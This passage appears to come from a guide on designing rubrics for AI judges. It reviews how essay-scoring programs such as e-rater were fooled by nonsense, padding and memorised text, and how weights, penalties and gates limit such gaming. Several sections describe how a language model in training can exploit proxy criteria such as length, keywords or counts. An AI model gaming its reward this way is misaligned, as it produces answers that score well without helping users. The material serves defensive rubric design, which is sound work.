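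In the later version, the researchers deliberately replaced sound criteria with ones that rewarded a keyword, a heading, a length or a count. The panel of simulated experts rated the criteria as much less essential after the change. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean rating fell by 0.80 for GDPval's rubrics and by 0.61 for Terminal-Bench's. A model may therefore rate a criterion as inessential even when it fails to call the rubric hackable. Asking a model how essential each criterion is may be more useful than asking whether the rubric can be gamed, but this is a guess because the two results come from different models and different rubrics.

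### Essay scoring by proxy

Programs that score essays have rewarded surface features since the 1960s, and candidates in high-stakes examinations have had good reason to exploit this. Ellis Page, who developed the first system, called the quality an examiner cares about a "trin" and a measurable stand-in for it a "prox". For example, a student with good diction probably uses less common words, so a program that cannot judge diction can count the words that are not on a list of common ones. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), a critique by a retired director of writing programmes at MIT, also uses Page's terms.

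Perelman's main target is e-rater, the essay-scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Version 2 of e-rater, from 2006, measured vocabulary complexity by how rare and how long the words were. According to Perelman, it calculated organisation and development from the number of paragraphs and their average length. A regression on human-scored essays then weighted the measures so that their sum came as close as possible to the human scores.

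This worked reasonably well on essays written in good faith. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises a study that collected test essays and coursework samples from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. Trained raters marked the coursework. E-rater couldn't follow an argument, but its scores for the test essays predicted the coursework marks almost as well as a single human rater's did, with a correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.31. E-rater also came within one point of the human score for 93% of essays, compared with 99% for two human raters. The 93% figure overstates its accuracy, because e-rater gave mostly middling scores, which are seldom far off on a six-point scale.

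These correlations came from students who were trying to write well. Perelman compares the proxies to shelves of books in a private library. A visitor can reasonably infer that the owner reads a lot, but the owner may have bought the books by the foot to give that impression.

### Attempts to fool the scorer

ETS tested this weakness in its essay-scoring program, e-rater, in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). Experts in writing, computational linguistics and related fields wrote essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low, and human experts marked the same essays for comparison. The writers found it easier to get an undeserved high score than an undeserved low one. At the time, repeating the same paragraphs many times was enough to get an inflated score, and varied sentences, connecting phrases and sophisticated vocabulary also worked. Powers and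 colleagues warned that e-rater could fail if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

Perelman went further in 2014, when he and three students built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The team built it over four weekly meetings, and its essays got high scores from all four scoring programs they could access. An opinion piece in Education Week (2014) describes a demonstration in which a nonsense essay scored 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile.

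To test e-rater, Perelman submitted 19 pairs of essays through ETS's online practice test. All 38 scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the program's limit of 1,000. He made the long essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. He doesn't report how long the lower-scoring essays were, so his experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. However, ETS's own research, as summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, found that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays. Perelman also cites a test by Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, in which several early programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

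Researchers at ETS later repeated the BABEL experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 106,000 nonsense essays for 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks but made little difference on a fourth. It made no difference on the fifth, which asks candidates to compare two sources, even though it had a measure of how well an essay used them.

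According to Cahill and colleagues, the nonsense essays were easy to tell from the real ones because the two groups didn't overlap at all on vocabulary, but e-rater's formula had no way to treat an extreme value as suspicious. It multiplied each feature by its weight and added up the results, so an absurd number of rare words counted as an excellent vocabulary.

Milder tricks raised scores less. In another ETS experiment from 2014, summarised by Cahill and colleagues, Bejar and three co-authors replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The finding and the objection may both be right, since swapping ten words gains a candidate little, while a generator that swaps nearly all of them gains a lot. A determined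 student's gain would fall somewhere in between, but neither experiment measured it.

Higgins and Heilman (again as Cahill and colleagues summarise them) tested the three open-source programs that had done best in a public competition on scoring short answers. They altered real answers by adding length, repeating words from the question or inserting general academic vocabulary. Some of these changes affected the scores considerably, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the program, and they concluded that nobody could predict it from the program's design alone. This probably holds for a rubric and its judge as well, so a writer who wants to know whether padding raises scores has to test it.

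### Text memorised in advance

Candidates can't use a nonsense generator in an exam, but they can memorise fluent paragraphs, and ETS found signs of this in real scores. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools were teaching students to memorise long passages. A human reader might notice that a memorised passage was somewhat off topic and mark it down, but e-rater would give it credit for its grammar and organisation.

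Perelman quotes this explanation and offers another, that e-rater misses many wrong or missing articles, a common error among Mandarin speakers. Wendler and Bridgeman note that the gap didn't appear for candidates from Taiwan, who share the language. This counts against the second explanation and makes coaching more plausible, but it doesn't prove coaching was the cause, because candidates from the two places may differ in other ways. E-rater also gave African American candidates lower scores than human raters did. Perelman thinks this is because e-rater is better at spotting non-standard verb forms than many other errors. If so, scoring surface features can penalise good arguments for their form as well as reward empty text.

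TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, from a website for people preparing for the TOEFL test of English, describes coaching based on the assumption that an argument about health can support almost any position. The student memorises an opening sentence claiming that a topic, left blank, can improve our physical condition, and fills in the blank during the test. This is cleverer than BABEL because the text makes sense and names the right topic. The method is older than e-rater. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement tests at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers with "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

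### How the test makers replied

ETS's best defence was to keep human raters. In the procedure Wendler and Bridgeman describe, a person scores each GRE essay and e-rater only checks the result. If the two agree, the human score stands; otherwise a second person reads the essay, and the final score is based on the human scores alone. Candidates who fool e-rater gain nothing unless they also fool the human raters.

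By 2020, the procedure seems to have changed. According to an ETS web page from that year, which Perelman quotes, the final score is the average of the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree. A nonsense essay would still fail, because the large disagreement between the two scores would bring in a second reader. An essay containing memorised text could gain a little. If a person gave it 4 and e-rater gave it 5, and ETS counted this as close agreement, the final score would be 4.5.

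ETS also added warning flags to e-rater for essays that are repetitive or off-topic, that copy the question, or that have an unusual length or structure. The repetition flag, which sends essays straight to human raters, came out of the original study, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short later version of their report. To detect BABEL essays, Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's measurements. It separated 21,851 nonsense essays from 19,409 genuine ones without error.

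Any such detector might wrongly flag honest candidates, so they also ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations. Their summary lists 76 flagged essays, but the breakdown by task adds up to 90, of which 76 came from a single task. Either count gives a rate of around one in five thousand. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or no score.

The detector works for the attack it was built for, but Cahill and colleagues point out that an essay with some nonsense mixed into sensible text would be harder to catch. They tried a more general measure, semantic cohesion, which is the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. Nonsense essays scored lower on average than real essays in all five tasks, with little overlap in four of them. On the task with two sources, nonsense essays averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.103, with considerable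 overlap. Cohesion could also become a surface feature, because a candidate could probably raise it by repeating closely related words.

Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since no student could use BABEL in an examination. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center criticizes ETS for choosing to catch the people who exposed the fault instead of correcting the scoring. That criticism is a little unfair, because the 2016 version changed the scoring and lowered many of the scores. But most of the nonsense essays still scored far higher than they deserved.

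ETS's researchers also doubted that real candidates would produce such text. Perelman agrees about BABEL's output but argues that students can easily learn to pad their essays and memorise long words. The coaching manuals suggest that he's right.

### What carries over to AI judges

The BABEL results don't show that an AI judge would give high marks to nonsense. E-rater had no written criteria and no understanding of the essays it scored, and it reduced each one to about a dozen numbers. A modern language model reads the whole text and would almost certainly detect that a sentence about gravity transmitting pendulums to remuneration is meaningless.

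They do show what happens when a score depends on proxies, and a rubric can create the same problem with any judge. If a criterion gives two points for at least five facts, a judge has to award them for five facts about snow and penguins, even if it understands every sentence. ETS measured paragraphs and rare words because its program couldn't assess meaning. A capable judge can, so a rubric writer who asks it to look for a keyword gives up its main advantage over e-rater.

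The rubric may be even worse than e-rater in one respect. ETS fitted e-rater's weights to human scores, so its features at least predicted quality in essays that weren't written to game it. Someone who adds "at least five facts" to a rubric usually has no evidence that good answers contain more facts than bad ones.

The doubt about real candidates doesn't apply to language models. Students must memorise their filler and type it under time pressure, but a language model can easily write 900 fluent words on any topic. It also receives scores for many attempts during training, so it can learn a rewarded trick without coaching.

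A judge's understanding of the text also can't be relied on to correct a loose criterion. Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests that small judges sometimes reward the appearance of an answer even when the criterion asks for substance. On RubricBench, where the losing answer was often longer or better formatted, some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. A rubric that rewards length would reinforce these tendencies.

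The human second reader carries over best of the defences, though few projects can afford one for every answer. A cheaper version is to compare the rubric's scores with an overall judgment on a sample of answers and have a person read the cases where the two conflict. Detectors carry over less well. A check for repetition or copied text takes little work and is worth having, but each detector covers only one trick and leaves the criterion that rewarded it in the rubric.

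### Tying credit to substance

A rubric should count items only if the task asks for a quantity, as when a user wants five study tips. Qi and colleagues' model rubric for this request gives one point for each of five tips, provided that the tip doesn't repeat another and comes with a concrete example of how to apply it. This prevents the simplest padding but still rewards bad advice. "Study in the dark, for example by switching off your lamp" would earn a point because it is a distinct tip with an example. The criterion should also require that the tip would plausibly help someone study.

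A count is safe only if each item has to be relevant, different from the others and supported by something. Support can mean a reason, an example or a source, depending on the task. These replacements follow that rule:

| Surface criterion | How to meet it cheaply | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten pros | Rephrase three pros until there are ten | Gives up to three different pros that matter for this user's choice, each with a reason |
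| At least five citations | Cite loosely related papers | Each figure has a source, and the source contains that figure |
| At least 800 words | Repeat the introduction as a conclusion | Covers each of the listed points |
| Uses the term "inflation" | Mention it anywhere | Explains that the same savings will buy less if prices rise |

The "up to" in the first row matters because without an upper limit, every additional pro would earn another point, much as every additional rare word helped a BABEL essay. A threshold such as "at least ten" gives no credit for items beyond the tenth, but it encourages padding to reach ten.

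The last row replaces a required term with a relation between ideas. A writer can insert a term without understanding it, but it is harder to state by accident how two ideas are connected. A memorised sentence can still state the relation correctly, which is acceptable for most rubrics because the reader learns the same thing either way. When the writer's own understanding matters, the task has to change. ETS, for example, wrote variants of its essay questions that asked about a specific aspect of the topic, so that a memorised response wouldn't fit.

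Deleting the criterion is better than making it stricter, because the seasons task doesn't ask for any number of facts. A stricter count, such as two different details that help to explain the seasons, would be harder to satisfy with padding, but it would still reward Answer A for mentioning the year-long orbit and give Answer B nothing extra for a complete explanation in plain words.

The criterion about the tilt also needs work. It now accepts any wording, but it still pays for a bare mention, which is how the list of unrelated facts earned two points. It should ask what the tilt does:

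| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B | List of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the southern half of the Earth has summer in December ("Southern Hemisphere" also counts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains in everyday words any scientific term it uses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the Earth's tilt to explain why one half has summer, whether or not the explanation is right (a bare mention of the tilt is not enough) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
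| Says that the half leaning towards the Sun has summer because its sunlight is more direct or its days are longer (being nearer to the Sun is not the reason) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **3** | **6** | **2** |

Any answer that meets the last criterion also meets the one before it. This overlap is deliberate, so that an answer earns two points for connecting the tilt to summer and two more for getting the connection right. A writer who doesn't want to reward a wrong explanation can delete the first of these criteria. The list would then beat Answer A by 2 points to 1, which is defensible, since a child would learn nothing false from the list.

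## Missing criteria, and errors that cost nothing

Answer B now gets full marks, 6 out of 6. It would score the same if it were padded to 600 words, because no criterion checks the task's limit of 150. It would also score the same with a serious factual error added, as long as the right explanation was still there, because no criterion penalises such errors.

### Requirements that no criterion covers

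Aich and colleagues give annotators a procedure for finding missing criteria. The annotator lists what the task requires, looks for a criterion that covers each item, and reports a fault if any item has none. The list includes the parts the user asked for, anything the answer must or must not do, and the required format, order and sections. It also includes qualities clearly implied by the kind of task, for example that code should work.

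In one example of a faulty rubric, a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line. The rubric gives ten points for a professional tone and five for grammar and spelling, so an email of any length can earn all 15 without a subject line.

For the seasons task, the procedure gives this result:

| Requirement | Original draft | Current rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the seasons | "Comprehensive", "all facts correct" | Two criteria, on the tilt and the sunlight |
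| Write for a ten-year-old | "Clear", "easy to follow" | Scientific terms in everyday words |
| Use at most 150 words | None | None |
| Say which hemisphere has summer in December | None | The southern half |

The writer added a criterion for the hemisphere earlier, when working out what "comprehensive" should mean, but the word limit still needs one. A program can count the words, and the rubric can include a one-point deduction for answers over 150 words. Answer A has 69 words and Answer B has 29, so their scores don't change.

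Aich and colleagues use the label "missing" only when the rubric ignores a requirement completely. If a criterion mentions the requirement vaguely, or without giving the judge a way to check it, the fault is subjective or ungrounded wording. The writer has to add a criterion for a missing requirement, but only reword the existing criterion for a wording fault.

Reviewing a rubric's criteria one by one won't reveal that others are missing. Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria from 60 expert-written rubrics and had simulated experts rate how essential the criteria were. The average rating stayed about as high as before the deletions, because it covered only the criteria that remained.

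### Finding criteria and choosing among them

A language model can suggest criteria that a writer has overlooked, but somebody then has to choose among the suggestions. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) argues that choosing is the harder part. It tested four tasks in due diligence, the checks that lawyers and other advisers make before a company merger or purchase. Each task had 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract provisions or following a company or person from one document to the next. It produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which together matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

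A usable rubric has to be much shorter. The researchers therefore ranked the candidates by how close each was in meaning to its five nearest neighbours, so that points the model had made repeatedly came first. For comparison, they also made a selection with the expert rubric in hand, each time adding the candidate that covered the most remaining expert criteria. The table shows the share of expert criteria covered:

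| Candidates kept | Ranked by similarity | Chosen with the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Karkehabadi and colleagues call the difference the coverage-selection gap. It is 52.7 percentage points for a rubric of 60 criteria. They conclude that ranking, not generation, limits what models can do.

The numbers support this conclusion only for a weak ranking method. If a candidate has five close neighbours, the pool probably contains six versions of it, so the method tends to fill the rubric with duplicates. The numbers also reveal little about how well a language model would rank criteria, because a similarity formula produced the ranking. The researchers did try two ways of having a model select criteria, and both discarded useful ones. But when they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a rubric in a single call, the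 rubric covered about 78% of the expert criteria, more than twice as many as the 60 top-ranked candidates did, though it may have contained more than 60 criteria.

The test is also small and covers one field. The same model wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched the expert criteria, and no person checked its decisions. Generated rubrics recovered far fewer of the human criteria on RubricBench, so the 87.6% may depend heavily on the documents and the size of the pool.

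The study found during development that each new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the old ways added at most 1.5. A writer who asks a model for help should therefore have it start from different places, such as the user's request, the source material and typical mistakes, instead of asking for a longer list. The writer can then use the list of requirements to select criteria, keeping a candidate if it covers something that no other criterion does.

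### Why errors escape

A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain by reading the task and a few good answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an answer can be misleading, bloated, off the point, overconfident or subtly false in more ways than anyone can list. Most of the weight in the rubrics they analysed therefore goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something. A fluent answer that mentions every expected topic can earn all of those points even if much of what it says is false.

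*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for gaps in a rubric by having a model write bad answers that pass it. In the first of the paper's two examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. In the second, an answer explains convergence incorrectly but passes because the criterion for the definition is too loose.

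The second gap is easier to close, because the writer knew that the definition mattered. Suppose the question is about the convergence of a sequence, and the criterion requires the answer to state that the terms get closer and closer to a value. The terms 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on get closer and closer to −1, but they converge to 0. A better criterion requires the answer to state that the terms eventually stay within any distance of the limit, however small.

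The mistake about Asia is harder to deal with because nobody would have predicted it. Yang and colleagues add the missing factual check, but its wording needs care. A criterion that requires the answer to name the right continent would fail the correct reply "Paris". A criterion that forbids naming the wrong continent would catch the mistake about Asia but miss an answer that puts Paris on the Danube.

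### Making errors cost something

One remedy is to add a criterion for each known misconception. For a question about what causes the seasons, the obvious misconception is that summer comes when the Earth is nearer to the Sun. Without a criterion for it, an answer can give this reason alongside the right one and lose no points. A specific criterion is easy for a judge to apply, but it catches only errors that the rubric's writer thought of.

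A general accuracy criterion catches more errors if the judge has a reference to check against. *ARES* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, produces the question, the reference answer and the rubric from the same source document, and requires every rubric to include negative criteria. A short reference text on the seasons would let the judge catch an answer that says the Sun travels round the Earth. If the reference doesn't cover a claim, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. A single verdict on accuracy also gives a small error about the angle of the Earth's tilt the same weight as a false explanation of summer, so the most serious errors still need their own criteria.

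Either kind of criterion can add points when an answer avoids the error or deduct points when it makes the error. The next table compares these options for the false reason about distance. It includes a blank page and a version of Answer B that adds, "It is also warmer there because that half is nearer to the Sun."

| Treatment of the false reason | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B with false reason | Blank page |
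|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (current rubric) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Two points for avoiding it | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Two points off for giving it | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| No points for the right reason if the false one is there too | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

(The blank page gets a point in every row because it leaves no scientific term unexplained.)

Adding points and deducting them put the answers in the same order, but adding points again rewards the blank page. A deduction seems better here, and a larger one would put Answer A below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications misleads the user rather than just failing to help.

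HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives errors more weight than many rubrics do. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 22.5% of the weight is on criteria that check correctness or forbid something. Yang and colleagues tested small models on the harder conversations, and the models did so badly that some of their average scores would have been cut to zero. The researchers limited each score to between 0 and 1 before averaging so that they could still compare the models.

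The last row of the table uses what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls a failure clause, a condition that cancels the credit for one part of the rubric whatever else the answer contains. In medicine, delaying urgent care is one such condition. Points from other parts of the rubric can still make up for the loss. The clause can't take away more than its own part is worth, so Answer A, which had already lost those two points, still scores 0.50.

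To keep the judge from misreading negative criteria, *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains that such a criterion may describe what a good answer would do, but only to explain the fault. The verdict depends on whether the fault is present. Yazdani and colleagues use a separate prompt to check whether the answer commits a "pitfall", which can also be an omission. Penalties for omissions can easily duplicate other criteria. If a rubric gives two points for naming the southern half and takes two off for failing to name it, an answer that names it scores four points more than one that doesn't.

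### Good answers and excellent ones

Suppose a third reply, Answer C, reads: "The Earth leans to one side, and it keeps leaning the same way as it travels round the Sun. In December the southern half leans towards the Sun, so its sunlight is more direct and it has summer. Half a year later the Earth is on the other side of the Sun, and it's the northern half's turn."

Answers B and C both score 6 out of 6, although only Answer C explains why the seasons change. Matching requirements to criteria didn't reveal this gap, because the procedure calls for only one criterion per requirement and "explain the seasons" already had two. RIFT's April version calls a rubric "low signal" if it gives similar scores to answers of different quality, which this rubric does only for the best answers.

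Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this is where errors in scoring do the most damage in training. Training tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. In theory, the best compromise gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model change more. Because the reward is in the exponent, the highest-scoring answers soon dominate, and the order of the poor ones hardly matters.

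Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.05. A reward that ranks all the answers correctly raises the average to 0.95. The average still reaches 0.95 if the reward reverses the order of the worse half, but only 0.55 if it reverses the order of the better half. A low-signal rubric is more likely to produce ties, which do less harm. If all the answers in the better half tie, the average is 0.75.

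To break such ties, Zhang and colleagues show a model two answers and the current rubric, and have it turn the differences into new or revised criteria. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics refined in different ways and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

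| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Same, with answers from a wider range of models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Great pairs helped more in all three fields, as the theory predicts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests, so part of the gain could reflect its own biases. But on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the score also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues on nine sets of answer pairs, judges using rubrics refined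 this way picked the better answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.1% for judges using rubrics written from the prompt alone.

The refined rubrics are still unreliable on strong answers. On pairs from Qwen3-8B, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and refinement with four great pairs raised this to 49.2%. These figures count ties as errors, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

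Refinement also does little about errors that a rubric doesn't penalize. Only 6.6% of the changes in the health rubrics introduced a penalty or prohibition, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones. The most common change, at 16.7%, required the answer to state or justify something explicitly. A writer who refines a rubric only by comparing great answers may therefore add requirements but few penalties.

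A penalty can also stop distinguishing between answers if they all avoid the obvious form of the fault. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has a model rewrite such a penalty to catch subtler or partial forms of the same fault, while still catching everything it caught before. The wider penalty could also catch good answers. In the seasons rubric, a penalty for hinting that distance causes summer might catch the harmless phrase "leans towards the Sun".

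With a criterion for the change of seasons and two deductions, the rubric now separates all three answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the southern half of the Earth has summer in December ("Southern Hemisphere" also counts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains in everyday words any scientific term it uses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the Earth's tilt to explain why one half has summer, whether or not the explanation is right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
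| Says that the half leaning towards the Sun has summer because its sunlight is more direct or its days are longer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Says that the two halves take turns having summer as the Earth travels round the Sun | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives being nearer to the Sun as a reason for summer | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Has more than 150 words (counted by a program) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (out of 8)** | | **3** | **6** | **8** |

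## Weights and rules for combining criteria

The seasons rubric now puts Answers A, B and C in the right order. Answer D copies Answer C but swaps the two halves of the Earth, so the child reads that the northern half has summer in December. It loses one point and scores 7 out of 8, while Answer B, which is entirely true, scores 6.

Each criterion in the rubric is clear, checkable and relevant, but the weights are flawed. The task requires both an explanation and a hemisphere, and the hemisphere is worth only an eighth of the points.

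### Points in the wrong places

Aich and colleagues illustrate what they call miscalibrated weighting with a memo on whether to freeze a project called Palisade for external review. The faulty rubric gives five points for the correct filename, five for reporting a certain error figure, five for clear headings and one for the recommendation, so a memo that recommends nothing can still score 15 of 16. The better rubric gives five points for the recommendation, three for the figure and one for the filename, so a memo without a recommendation scores at most 4 of 9.

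They measure the fault with three statistics. All three need a panel that votes on whether each criterion is essential. A criterion is "core", and belongs to the set $C$, if most of the panel votes for it. If $s_i$ is criterion $i$'s share of all the points, counting deductions as positive, then

$$\text{failure score retention}=1-\min_{i\in C}s_i,\qquad \text{core weight share}=\sum_{i\in C}s_i$$

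Failure score retention is the most that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting everything else. Core weight share is the part of the score that depends on core criteria at all. Ordering calibration is the rank correlation between the weights and the panel's votes. It is 1 if the criteria with more votes always have more points, and negative if they tend to have fewer. Suppose that the whole panel calls the recommendation essential and nobody votes for anything else in the memo:

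| Statistic | Weights 5, 5, 5, 1 | Weights 5, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure score retention (lower is better) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Core weight share (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Ordering calibration (higher is better) | −1 | 0.87 |

Failure score retention is hard to interpret for long rubrics. Twenty core criteria with equal weights give 0.95 even if the weights are exactly right, and 0.95 is also the average Aich and colleagues found in 60 expert-written rubrics. The other two statistics responded differently when the researchers moved points from core criteria to the rest in 35 rubrics. Ordering calibration fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the first step and then hardly changed, while core weight share kept falling, from 0.72 to 0.08. So ordering calibration can reveal that the weights are wrong, but core weight share is a better indicator of how wrong they are.

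Half of the 60 rubrics came from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench. The panel rated every criterion the same in 12 of the rubrics, so no correlation could be calculated for them. In the other 48, ordering calibration averaged only 0.195 and was negative in 10. Given the sample size, the true rate of negative values could plausibly be from about 12% to 34%.

The panel was again GPT-5.5 playing five experts it invented from each task's instructions, so its five votes were not independent. Any value below zero counts as backwards, however small, and in a short rubric one changed vote might flip the sign. The rubric writers may also have had good reasons for their weights that the instructions didn't mention.

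### Stated weights and actual influence

The judge can also make a criterion's influence differ from its stated weight. Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score for how confident the judge is. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. A two-point criterion with a gain of 0.4 counts as much as a one-point criterion with a gain of 0.8.

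Fan and colleagues tried to correct uneven gains by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. They used Mistral-7B as the judge and calculated the gains from the true labels. Rescaling usually made the rankings worse, and on one dataset the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A low gain often means that the judge can't assess the criterion well, so rescaling amplifies the judge's errors along with the criterion's influence. Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts left only 31.4% of sets ranked correctly, partly because many answers tied. Mistral-7B is a small model, and a better judge would probably have more even gains. Still, a rubric writer who wants a criterion to matter more needs to check that raising its weight changes the order of some answers.

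### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The three statistics of Aich and colleagues assume that points add up, and they did not measure gates or other rules. The next table applies several rules to the seasons answers:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rubric | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Three points for the hemisphere instead of one | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
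| Two points off for naming the northern half | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gate: zero without the right hemisphere, or with the false reason | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst criterion: the score is that of the criterion the answer does worst on | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the hemisphere criterion a larger weight puts Answer D below Answer B, but it also raises the score of Answer A, which names the correct hemisphere while teaching the child something false. Deducting points for a wrong hemisphere affects only Answer D. It also treats a wrong hemisphere as worse than a missing one, which seems right for a child who will believe the answer. The seasons rubric therefore uses the deduction.

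Weights and deductions both let an answer earn back lost points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Under a weighted sum, deleting the most important recommendation lowered an answer's score by 0.9 points out of 100, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, more than enough to offset the deletion.

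A gate prevents this trade. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a mild version, which sorts the criteria into a few groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. With the wording unchanged, naming an item no longer raised the score. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, possibly because many of these answers were already failing the group. The drop grew to 2.2 points when a model rewrote each group as a single requirement with a failure clause.

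*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a stricter gate. It divides criteria into essential and additional ones, and gives an answer zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. An answer that partly meets just one essential criterion and fully meets the rest keeps its weighted sum. This prevents an answer from making up for an essential failure by meeting additional criteria, but a small difference in one verdict can reduce its score to zero.

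A gate fails any answer that misses an essential criterion, so it is sensitive to judge errors. The best judges in Peng and colleagues' test were wrong on about one in twenty criteria for research reports. If a judge wrongly fails good answers at that rate, and its errors are independent, a faultless answer has a 23% chance of failing a gate with five essential criteria. In a sum of twenty equally weighted criteria, one such error lowers the score by 5%. A gate should therefore have only a few criteria, all of which the judge gets right almost every time.

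Gates also hide differences among failures. Answer A, Answer D and the blank page all score zero, although Answer D explains the seasons correctly. A cap is less severe. If a wrong hemisphere capped the score at 0.50, Answer D would score 0.50 and Answer A would still score 0.38.

The worst-criterion rule treats every criterion as a gate. It suits short lists of strict requirements, such as valid JSON with the right keys, where failing one makes the file useless. It is far too harsh for most writing, and in the table it gives Answer B the same score as a blank page. In training, it can give every answer to a question the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a similar rule that merged all the criteria into a single requirement, and in about two thirds of cases the eight answers to a question all got the same reward.

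Grouping has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose three criteria have equal weight and a model meets each of them one time in ten, independently. Under a sum, learning to meet the first criterion always earns its full weight. If the three form a group, the model gets the group's points only when it also meets the other two, which happens one time in a hundred, so the same progress earns about 3% as much. For a model that meets each criterion nine times in ten, the same progress earns about 2.4 times as much under grouping as under a sum. Grouping therefore gives a weak model little reward for improving on a single criterion until it can meet the others more often.

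### Credit that depends on other credit

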